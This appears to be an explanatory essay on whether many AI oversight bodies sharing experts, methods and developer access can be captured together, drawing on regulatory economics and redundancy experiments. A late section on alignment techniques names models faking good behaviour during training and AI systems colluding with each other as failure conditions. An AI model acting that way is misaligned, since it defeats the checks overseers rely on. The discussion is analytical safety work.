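# Correlated capture in networks of AI regulators that share experts, methods and developer access

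## How AI oversight is divided among national institutes, and what capture means

No single body oversees the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Several governments have set up AI institutes, state-backed technical bodies that test new models and study their risks. The European Union has a regulator with a law to enforce. Third-party evaluators, organizations outside both the developers and the state, also test models or audit safety practices. Some observers see this division as a protection, because a developer that wanted to bend oversight in its favour would have to win over each body separately. Others question how much protection it gives, because the bodies draw on the same experts, funders, evaluation firms and test methods, and most of them depend on the developers for access to the models.

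A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In a network of oversight bodies, each body is a node, and anything several nodes draw on is a shared input. Sceptics worry about correlated capture, in which one influence sways several nodes at once by acting on a shared input.

### The Network and its members

The main formal link between the national bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Accounts of its origin differ slightly. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, credits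 the agency's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it "helped launch" the Network.

The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members agreed there to focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI, and the UK became the Network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the change followed the renaming of the British and American institutes, both originally called AI Safety Institutes.

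Under the new mandate, members work to agree on how to test AI. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports agreement that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and estimate uncertainty. Members had not settled how much to disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, or how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone. By the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had completed a first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators that builds on an existing NIST publication. Members have also run some tests jointly. They still have national interests, and NIST says that CAISI takes part partly to support practices that "reflect American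 values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The members differ most in what they can compel developers to do. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank brief from autumn 2024, found that the European Commission's AI Office was the only member body with regulatory powers, because it is responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act. The UK and the US relied on voluntary commitments from companies. According to NIST's February 2026 description, CAISI still takes a voluntary approach, writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards.

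Voluntary testing lets developers choose who tests their models. Some AI companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work, but the same freedom would let a company choose a lenient tester. Voluntary testing can also foster good relations, which bring information that a distant regulator might never get. The institute, for example, reports a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data. CFG saw the opposite difficulty at the AI Office, which has to win the trust of the companies against which it enforces the law.

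The ten members also differ in how much of a check they can provide. When CFG compared them, the UK institute had £100 million in funding, while its American counterpart had $10 million for the year. Most members were still setting up, and only the UK institute had published evaluations. Judging how well the network resists capture therefore requires knowing how many members can examine a frontier model in depth, not just how many members there are.

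### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture goes back to *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971), although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, whereas the common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm lawfully has, by seeking subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, or official price-fixing. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

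He also offered a statistical test, using the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits varied widely, and trucks were then taking freight from the railroads. Stigler found that the rules followed the interests of the groups that cared most about them. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks were less of a threat to the railroads.

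Reasoning of this sort, from who gains to what the rule was for, is what Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to. An industry can gain from a rule through coincidence or a regulator's mistake, or simply because the rule serves the public and the industry happens to profit as well. Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when regulation, on paper or in practice, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it therefore has three things to supply:

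- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission grew, Olney wrote, the more it would see things as the railroads did. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard will leave some real capture undiagnosed.

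They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and a new agency. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

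The distinction between weak and strong capture also applies to AI testing. An institute that only advises has no rules to bend, so capture would have to appear in what it chooses to test, how it words its findings and what it leaves out. If an institute habitually described a developer's failings too gently but still got the worst of them fixed, the capture would be weak. If its mild reports instead led other bodies to stop looking, the capture would be strong, because the public might be safer without the institute.

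*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who describes capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". Voluntary testing fits that definition, but so does much ordinary and useful contact between companies and officials. The paper also gives reasons to expect trouble in AI in particular: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. When officials realize they don't know enough, they turn for expertise to the companies with a stake in the answer.

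### What policy experts say about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to find out how AI companies might exert such influence in practice. Its researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Thirteen were with people in American government, research and civil society, and four with staff of European and British think tanks. The researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence, asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time, and then asked for examples.

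| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who in turn influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
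| Media capture | Influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamp officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |
| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, private regulator capture, public relations | Trade staff with government, appeal to a common identity, use personal ties, influence auditors and standards bodies, campaign in public | Between 3 and 6 each |

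Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three raised Stigler's worry that companies would use rules to shut out competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not believe that US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues also warn against claiming that it was.

Interviews are a sensible way to study influence that mostly happens in private, and these show which channels informed observers saw in use and what they had witnessed. The counts show in how many conversations a channel came up as important. They don't measure how strongly it works, and the printed table may have prompted some of the answers. The sample is small, and Wei and colleagues chose it partly for convenience. No interview can establish that a dinner or a research grant changed a decision. The questions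 also concerned American policy in general, before the Network existed.

The list is still useful for thinking about many regulators at once, because the channels differ in how many regulators a single effort can reach. A donation or a private meeting influences one office, so a company would have to repeat it in every capital. Academic capture and influence over auditors and standards bodies work through intermediaries. If officials in London, Washington and Brussels all rely on the same studies or auditor, a company that influences that source affects all three.

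### Shared error, shared dependence and correlated capture

Suppose three institutes test a new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and all three report a low risk. Their agreement could have several causes.

In a case of **shared error**, all three used the same test suite, which understates what the model can do because it cuts off the model's attempts after too few steps. Nobody pressured anyone, and the staff all made the same honest mistake, which is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

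In a case of **shared dependence**, the low rating is correct, but all three institutes received the model from its developer under agreements that the developer can end at will. The developer could pressure all three by threatening to end those agreements, though it has never done so.

**Correlated capture** requires both pressure on the institutes and a resulting change in their reports. For example, a developer lets each of three institutes know that early access to its next model depends on a mild report. All three soften their findings, and they do so again at the next release.

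An outsider who had only the three reports could not tell these cases apart. A new test with a different method would expose the shared error, and contracts, budgets and staff lists would reveal the dependence. Establishing correlated capture requires more. It takes the three kinds of proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for, at more than one institute, and evidence that the same influence acted on each. Documents that show overlapping staff, money or methods establish that such capture is possible and perhaps more likely, but they are not evidence that it has occurred, and neither is a mistake that every institute made.

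These distinctions blur in two cases. The first is when a company contributed to the error. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry sometimes sets the metrics for safety, and that these can be misleading proxies for harm. If a developer promoted the faulty test suite because it knew the results would be flattering, honest staff at three institutes could take part in capture without knowing it. Carpenter and Moss's definition allows for this because it requires intent from the industry but not from the regulator.

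The other is deference that nobody has asked for. An institute might soften a report to protect its access although the developer has made no threat. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because the industry has not acted. Wei and colleagues come closer to including it, because their category of private threats covers implicit ones, and one of their examples is a regulator that declines to investigate a company because it expects a lawsuit. If several institutes each softened their reports based on their own guesses about what the developer would tolerate, the reports would be biased in the same direction, and an investigator would find no message to prove it.

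## The case that many regulators are harder to capture than one

The belief that divided power resists corruption is much older than AI. As *Separation of regulatory powers and development* (2005) recounts, Montesquieu warned in 1748 that all would be lost if one man or body made the laws, carried them out and judged disputes, and the American founders treated him as their authority. Economists began to model the idea much later. Their models offer a more exact argument for having several AI regulators than the appeal to checks and balances, and they show what the protection depends on.

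### Cost, exposure and conflicting interests

A developer facing ten regulators instead of one has to win over officials who work under different laws and answer to different governments. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, credits this argument to Susan Rose-Ackerman and Roger Congleton, who held that it may be best to increase the number of people an applicant must bribe to get a permit. Interest groups also coordinate their influence better when they all deal with one agency, according to Laffont and Martimort (1998) in *Transaction Costs, Institutional Design and the Separation of Powers*.

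These economists use the word "bribe" broadly. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) include job offers and campaign contributions. Early access to a developer's next model could likewise act as a bribe to an AI institute.

More officials can also mean more bribery. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1993 that when several officials control the same firm and each sets a bribe separately, the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues reply that this result takes the money at stake as given and ignores how a government could respond, for example by rewarding honest reports.

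Defenders of divided oversight also argue that capture works only if no regulator exposes it. If nine institutes play down a dangerous capability and the tenth publishes its test results, the nine will have to explain their findings. A developer that foresees this may not try to influence any of them. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, modelled a similar check on an agency that may side with the firm it regulates. In their model, consumers or journalists can investigate the agency, and if they find hard evidence of wrongdoing, they can ask a court to overrule its decision and punish it.

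In AI testing, an honest institute needs evidence that others can verify, and somebody must have the power to act on it. The argument also assumes that one sound institute is enough to expose a problem (an any-alarm rule), rather than that one captured institute is enough to let it through (a weakest-link rule).

The members of the Network also have different interests and powers. A government with a leading AI company at home has more to lose from a damning report than a government without one. A developer can threaten to stop cooperating with an institute that tests models by agreement, but the same threat carries less weight with the EU's AI Office, which enforces a law. A single threat or favour is therefore unlikely to work on every member.

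*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) makes the related argument that checks and balances in national constitutions work by setting the executive's interests against the legislature's while requiring both to agree on policy. The Network's members also have conflicting interests, but they aren't required to agree, so a developer can release a model even when they disagree about it.

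### How splitting information limits what a regulator can sell

Laffont and Martimort (1999) give the best-known formal version of the case in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*. They assume that regulators are self-interested and may collude with the firm they oversee. The firm has information about itself that the government lacks. Regulators exist to uncover it, and each can offer to keep quiet about what it finds in return for a bribe.

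When the government splits the work between two regulators, each has only some of the information about the firm and doesn't know what the other has learned, so it can't tell how much its silence is worth to the firm. A regulator that wants to be sure of a deal has to make an offer the firm would accept whatever the firm's circumstances, which limits how much the regulator can charge for its silence. The government can then keep regulators honest with smaller rewards.

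Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, published a simpler model of the same type, and Laffont sets out an earlier version of it in full. It runs as follows:

1. A firm supplies a public service at either low or high cost, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm gains by claiming high costs, because the government then pays it too much. This gain is the stake.
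2. Two tests can each reveal that costs are low, although either may find nothing. A regulator can hide the evidence but can't fake it.
3. A regulator with evidence can offer to hide it for a bribe of up to the whole stake. Secret payments are awkward to make and to spend, so the regulator enjoys only a fraction *k* of the bribe.
4. To prevent the deal, the government pays a reward for evidence. The reward must be at least as valuable to the regulator as the bribe. Economists call this condition a collusion-proofness constraint.

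Suppose first that one regulator runs both tests. It controls all the evidence, so its silence is worth the full stake whenever either test finds something. The government must be ready to pay *k* times the stake each time.

Now suppose that a different regulator runs each test. The first regulator finds evidence and considers taking a bribe to hide it, without knowing whether the second has found evidence too. If the second has, and reports it, the government learns the truth anyway and the firm has no reason to pay. So if the second regulator is honest, the first can expect a bribe only if the second test found nothing, and the same is true in reverse.

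The saving is easy to calculate. For a firm that has something to hide, the government's expected reward bill is:

- with one regulator, *k* × stake × (chance that at least one test finds evidence);
- with two regulators, *k* × stake × (chance that exactly one test finds evidence).

The difference is *k* × stake × (chance that both tests find evidence).

The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model has a serious flaw. Suppose silence is worth £10 million to the developer, a bribe reaches the regulator at full value (*k* = 1), and each of two tests has a 60% chance of finding the flaw. If the tests are independent, both find it 36% of the time and exactly one finds it 48% of the time. A regulator that has found the flaw knows there is a 60% chance that the other has found it too. The prospect of a £10 million bribe is therefore worth only £4 million to it, so a £4 million reward is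 enough to keep it honest. The table compares this case with three others, all with the same 84% chance that at least one test finds the flaw.

| Arrangement | Both tests find the flaw | Exactly one test finds it | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator runs both tests | 36% | 48% | £8.4 million |
| Two regulators with independent tests | 36% | 48% | £4.8 million |
| Two regulators whose findings overlap more | 60% | 24% | £2.4 million |
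| Two regulators that coordinate their offers to the developer | 36% | 48% | £8.4 million |

In Laffont's model, the government also adjusts how much output it orders from the firm. When rewards are expensive, it tries to shrink the stake by ordering less from firms that report high costs, so the public gets less of the service. Rewards are cheaper with two regulators, so the government can order more. As a side effect, a low-cost firm that escapes detection makes a larger profit than it would under a single regulator.

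The more the two regulators' findings overlap, the less the government has to pay in rewards. If both tests always found the same things, it would pay nothing, because a regulator tempted to hide evidence would know that the other had it too. Both might still stay silent, each trusting the other to do the same. Laffont shows that the government can prevent this by paying the full reward when only one regulator reports evidence and nothing when both do. This costs no more on average.

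If two regulators' tests find the same flaws, they also miss the same flaws, so the second regulator adds little information. This overlap in what regulators see is a separate problem from correlated capture.

### What the result depends on

The argument that several regulators are harder to capture than one assumes that they do not collude with each other. Laffont calls reliance on this assumption naive and the major weakness of all such arguments. If regulators can learn what the others have observed before they approach the firm, they can coordinate their demands, and the cost of keeping them honest returns to what it would be with one regulator. He thinks a government can partly remedy this by controlling what each regulator learns. Regulators that keep secrets from each other find it harder to strike a deal, which can make their collusion imperfect.

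He also warns that regulators that supervise one another can easily exchange favours. Two AI institutes that reviewed each other's reports could do this by each judging the other leniently.

Separate information matters just as much. The model depends on each regulator being unsure what evidence the other has when it decides whether to hide its own. Institutes that test an AI system together are likely to know each other's results before anyone publishes. Joint testing may well improve the science, but it removes the uncertainty that, in the model, keeps down the payment for hiding evidence.

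The result also depends on a government above the regulators that pays the rewards and acts on the reports. The Network's ten members have no such authority above them. Reputation might partly replace it, since an institute that alone exposed a serious flaw would gain standing and perhaps a larger budget. But an institute might still decide that the credit wasn't worth the risk of losing access to the next model.

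The model shows that, under certain conditions, dividing oversight can make capture harder even if every regulator can be bought. Whether existing AI institutes meet those conditions is a separate question that the model does not address.

### Separate monitors before and after an accident

Hiriart and colleagues split oversight into inspections before an accident and investigations after one. In their model, a firm runs a risky activity and can take costly precautions that make an accident less likely. The firm has too few assets to pay for the damage, so the government encourages care by rewarding it when no accident happens. If a monitor inspects the firm beforehand and finds that it skipped the precautions, the firm loses the reward. A monitor may also investigate after an accident. The firm can try to bribe either monitor to overlook its negligence.

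If the same body does both jobs, the firm can promise it a steady bribe whatever happens later. The model assumes that large bribes are disproportionately hard to pay, because they attract attention and money is difficult to siphon out of a company's accounts unnoticed. A steady series of small payments therefore delivers more value than one large payment of the same total.

A separate investigator makes it harder for the firm to bribe the first monitor. A successful investigation would uncover the bribe as well as the negligence, so the firm gains nothing by paying the monitor in that case. This leaves fewer outcomes in which the firm can pay the bribe, so each payment must be larger.

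Suppose that a careless firm has a 40% chance of an accident and that an investigation succeeds half the time. If the monitors are separate, the firm can pay the first one in only 80% of outcomes, whereas it can pay a single monitor in every outcome. A firm willing to spend £8 million on average can therefore offer £8 million to a single monitor or £10 million to a separate one. Suppose also that £8 million paid in secret is worth £6.7 million to the recipient and £10 million is worth £8 million. Separating the monitors then lowers the expected value of the bribe from £6.7 million to £6.4 million, so the government can deter it with a smaller reward. The gain is modest here, but it grows as investigations become more likely to succeed.

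In this model, an investigation after an accident is useful only if monitors are corruptible, because it threatens the bargain between the firm and the first monitor. If monitors are honest, the investigation has no effect because the firm has nothing left to lose.

The benefit disappears if large bribes are no harder to pay, per pound, than small ones. The model also rules out deals between the two monitors, and its main result assumes that the firm and the first monitor expect the second to be honest. When Hiriart and colleagues let the firm plan to bribe both, the government must pay the second monitor as well. In their worked example, separation is still better if inspections before an accident are frequent enough.

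Hiriart and colleagues illustrate the choice with Canadian aviation. For many years the Department of Transport set safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed airlines and crews, and investigated accidents. Concern about its independence grew until the government gave investigations to a new body, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The example fits their model, although they do not measure whether capture declined afterwards. The AI equivalent would be to keep the institute that tests an AI model before release out of the investigation if the model later causes harm, so that an institute that missed the danger does not investigate its own mistake.

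### Polycentric governance and the design of AI oversight

Political scientists have a broader argument for many centres of authority. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, used the word "polycentric" for arrangements in which many centres of decision-making are formally independent of one another. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) she argued that people who write rules for complicated settings will sometimes get them wrong. A single authority's mistake affects the whole region it governs, but when several authorities write rules in parallel, some are likely to do better and the rest can learn from them.

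Ostrom's argument is mainly about mistakes and applies only partly to capture. She accepted that powerful people can take over a small local system and run it for their own benefit, and she thought overlapping authorities gave victims somewhere else to seek help. This is close to the claim that one sound regulator can expose the rest. But powerful people in one fishing village have little influence over the next village, whereas the same few AI developers deal with every institute.

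Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the question to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. They found that a central institution would have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but could be slow and brittle. It would also struggle to impose strict rules and still attract many countries. Capture of a central regulator would be a clear example of brittleness, because no other body would be responsible for detecting it.

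They also considered forum shopping, in which a state or company goes to the institution most likely to give the answer it wants. A well-designed central body could prevent this, although they thought forum shopping is sometimes useful as a way around an institution that has stopped working. An AI developer that picks the most lenient institute for voluntary testing has no need to capture any of them.

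Cihon, Maas and Kemp judged that the outcome would depend on the design of the central institution. A badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, they argued, but they did not conclude that fragmentation is better. They thought it would probably persist for the time being and recommended watching whether the scattered institutions organized themselves. The Network, founded four years later, is an attempt at such self-organization, and its members remain formally independent.

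### Whether small regulators are cheaper to capture

The main objection is that dividing oversight among many regulators makes each one weaker. A small institute may have only a handful of people who can test an advanced model, so it needs more help from the developer. It has less standing in its own government, and losing two senior staff to industry could cripple it. If one strong regulator would cost a developer £100 million to win over and ten small ones would cost £5 million each, the developer could capture all ten for half the price.

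Laffont allows for part of this objection. He cites earlier work suggesting that specialized regulators strike secret deals more easily, which in his model means that they benefit from a larger share of each bribe. In the earlier example, if a £10 million bribe is worth £5 million to a single regulator, expected rewards come to £4.2 million. Two regulators with independent tests are cheaper to keep honest than one until the same bribe is worth £8.75 million to each of them, and more expensive above that value. The second regulator also has running costs, which lower this threshold.

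Theory does not settle which effect is larger. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee compared the capture of local and central governments and argued that decentralized government is not necessarily easier to capture. They also warned, in a passage that Laffont quotes, that "simple generalizations about relative capture" are hazardous. Laffont advised developing countries to begin with fairly centralized regulation of technical industries, because experts were scarce, and to divide it later as expertise grew. AI testing was at a similarly early stage in 2024, when CFG found published evaluations from only one member of the Network.

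Defenders of division can answer that the developer risks exposure as well as money, because any official it approaches improperly might reveal the approach. If each approach has a 10% chance of being revealed, approaching ten regulators instead of one raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 65%. Small regulators add to this protection even if each would be cheap to win over. The calculation assumes that the developer has to approach each regulator separately. Critics dispute this, pointing to the experts, funders and methods that regulators share.

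The argument also works only for regulators that have something to reveal. An institute that has never tested the model can report an improper attempt to influence it, but it has no evidence to contradict a false assurance that the model is safe. Splitting one capable institute into ten that can't run serious tests would create more officials for a developer to win over, but none would have the evidence that makes their independence useful. The case for many regulators is strongest where each has the staff, computing power and access to examine a model without relying on the others.

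## The case that shared inputs undo that protection

Critics of divided oversight argue that a developer may not have to approach each regulator separately. Their argument has four steps:

1. A second regulator adds protection only if it can catch what the first misses or resist what the first yields to.
2. AI institutes, regulators and private evaluators get their experts, test methods and access to models from the same few suppliers.
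3. Anyone who influences a supplier moves all its users in the same direction.
4. Each further regulator therefore adds little protection.

If this is right, a developer's risk of exposure is much lower than it seemed. If the ten regulators in the earlier example all relied on one evaluation firm, the developer could approach only that firm, leaving the regulators' own staff honest, and the risk would fall from 65% back to 10%.

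Catching a flaw and resisting pressure are different abilities, which complicates the argument's first step. Two institutes that use the same test suite will tend to miss the same flaws, but each can still expose what the other agrees to hide. Two institutes with different methods but the same funder may find more flaws between them, but the funder may persuade both to say nothing. Shared methods therefore mainly weaken detection, while shared funding or access mainly weakens resistance to pressure. The best experimental evidence concerns detection and comes from software engineering.

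### Knight and Leveson's experiment

A backup is useless if whatever disables the main system disables the backup too. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several nominally separate checks fail. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

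Some engineers hoped to protect software against such failures through N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system follows the majority. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs fail independently. They had 27 students write a program each, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read radar data for a simplified anti-missile system, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult the same reference books.

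Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. From each program's failure rate, Knight and Leveson could calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. That would happen on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. It actually happened on 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts.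 Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and the one from Irvine failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that the Virginia program failed on.

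Some of the shared mistakes were simple. One condition required the program to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry, not the specification, which they had corrected based on an earlier experiment. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several mistakes that others also made.

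Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method as its proponents described it. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the one their critics preferred. The group that analysed those programs, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

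Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered only one small problem and that they could not say whether the result extended to others. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

### Why separate work fails in the same places

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. They gave each input a difficulty, defined as the proportion of programmers in some large population whose programs would fail on it. Suppose that two programs come from two programmers picked at random. On an input with a difficulty of 40%, each program has a 40% chance of failing, so both fail 16% of the time. Averaging over all inputs gives a simple result:

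chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Difficulty nearly always varies, so programs will fail together more often than independence would imply, even if their authors never meet.

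The same reasoning applies to two institutes that look for flaws in AI models. Suppose each misses 10% of flaws on average. If all flaws are equally hard to find, 1% are missed by both institutes. Now suppose 80% of flaws are easy, and each institute misses only 2.5% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each misses 40%. Each institute still misses 10% overall, but 3.25% of flaws are now missed by both, more than three times as many as before.

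Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a majority vote, using a made-up but plausible spread of difficulties. Five programs voting together still failed about a hundred times less often than a single program, but they would have failed more than a hundred thousand times less often if their failures had been independent.

This explanation doesn't require a shared supplier. The programs fail together because some parts of the problem are harder than others, and institutes with entirely separate staff, budgets and methods would face the same difficulty. That strengthens the critics' claim that further regulators add less than they seem to. But it also makes the experiment poor evidence that shared inputs are to blame, or that removing them would help much. According to Shape of Code, people often suggest that the common specification caused many of the shared mistakes, but no known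 published study has tested this.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a reason to think that shared sources make matters worse. If one AI model writes software and another checks it, and both learned from the same code, they will tend to agree on what normal code looks like. The checker is then likely to miss the flaws that the writer is prone to make. The same could be true of evaluators who trained in the same laboratory. Ghanem supports the argument with measurements of correlated errors between AI models, but the wider claim that models which write, defend and attack software all fail together is still a hypothesis.

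### The same test with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screening and were then tested on a million random inputs.

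Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 often failed on the same inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using different agents did not prevent this. There were 158 pairs of programs written by different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

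The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A buyer who chose three programs written by different companies in different languages could have ended up with this mistake in all of them.

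Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and used the majority output of each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They take this as strong evidence that redundancy is worth having even when failures are correlated.

The averages can mislead, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. Two sound partners can easily outvote such a program. Voting helped much less with mistakes that several programs shared. Only 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of individual programs. The worst groups still failed 419 times each, apparently because at least two of their members had made the circle mistake.

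For AI oversight, this suggests that a second and third institute would protect well against a lapse at only one institute, but poorly against a lapse common to all of them. The number of institutes or countries involved can't be used to tell which kind of lapse is more likely.

### Alignment techniques that fail together

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply the same reasoning to AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Alignment techniques are methods of training or designing AI systems so that they do not cause harm. None is fully reliable, so developers increasingly speak of "defence in depth", in which several techniques back one another up. Dung and Mai point out that this helps less if the techniques fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent.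 If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail in 10% of cases, and nine of them add no protection.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. The table gives their judgements for five of the techniques:

- **human feedback**, which trains a model to give the answers that human raters prefer;
- **AI feedback**, which replaces the raters with another AI model;
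- **weak-to-strong training**, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- **debate**, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge;
- **representation engineering**, which alters how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty.

| Condition | Techniques it might defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Possibly debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
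| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
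| Models apply their safety training wrongly in new situations | All five |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current training methods, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three. A developer that combined them would have three layers of defence with many of the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition clearly threatens both. The remaining two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid more of the common weaknesses, but using them would substantially raise developers' costs or reduce performance.

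Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it is less reliable on its own. By the same reasoning, a middling institute with its own staff and methods might add more to a network of regulators than an excellent one that copies its neighbours.

The table records two researchers' reasoned judgement, which they call exploratory, rather than test results. It shows that two techniques share a weakness, but not that both would fail in the same case. The researchers left safety evaluations and governance out of the analysis, so it offers regulators a way to think about overlap but no evidence of how much overlap they have.

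### Objections from degree, disagreement and remaining protection

Defenders of divided oversight can accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to AI institutes, because no two institutes share everything. One may use the same test suite as another but hire from different universities, and a third may have its own tests but depend on the same developer for access. Saying that they all rely on "the same few suppliers" exaggerates the overlap.

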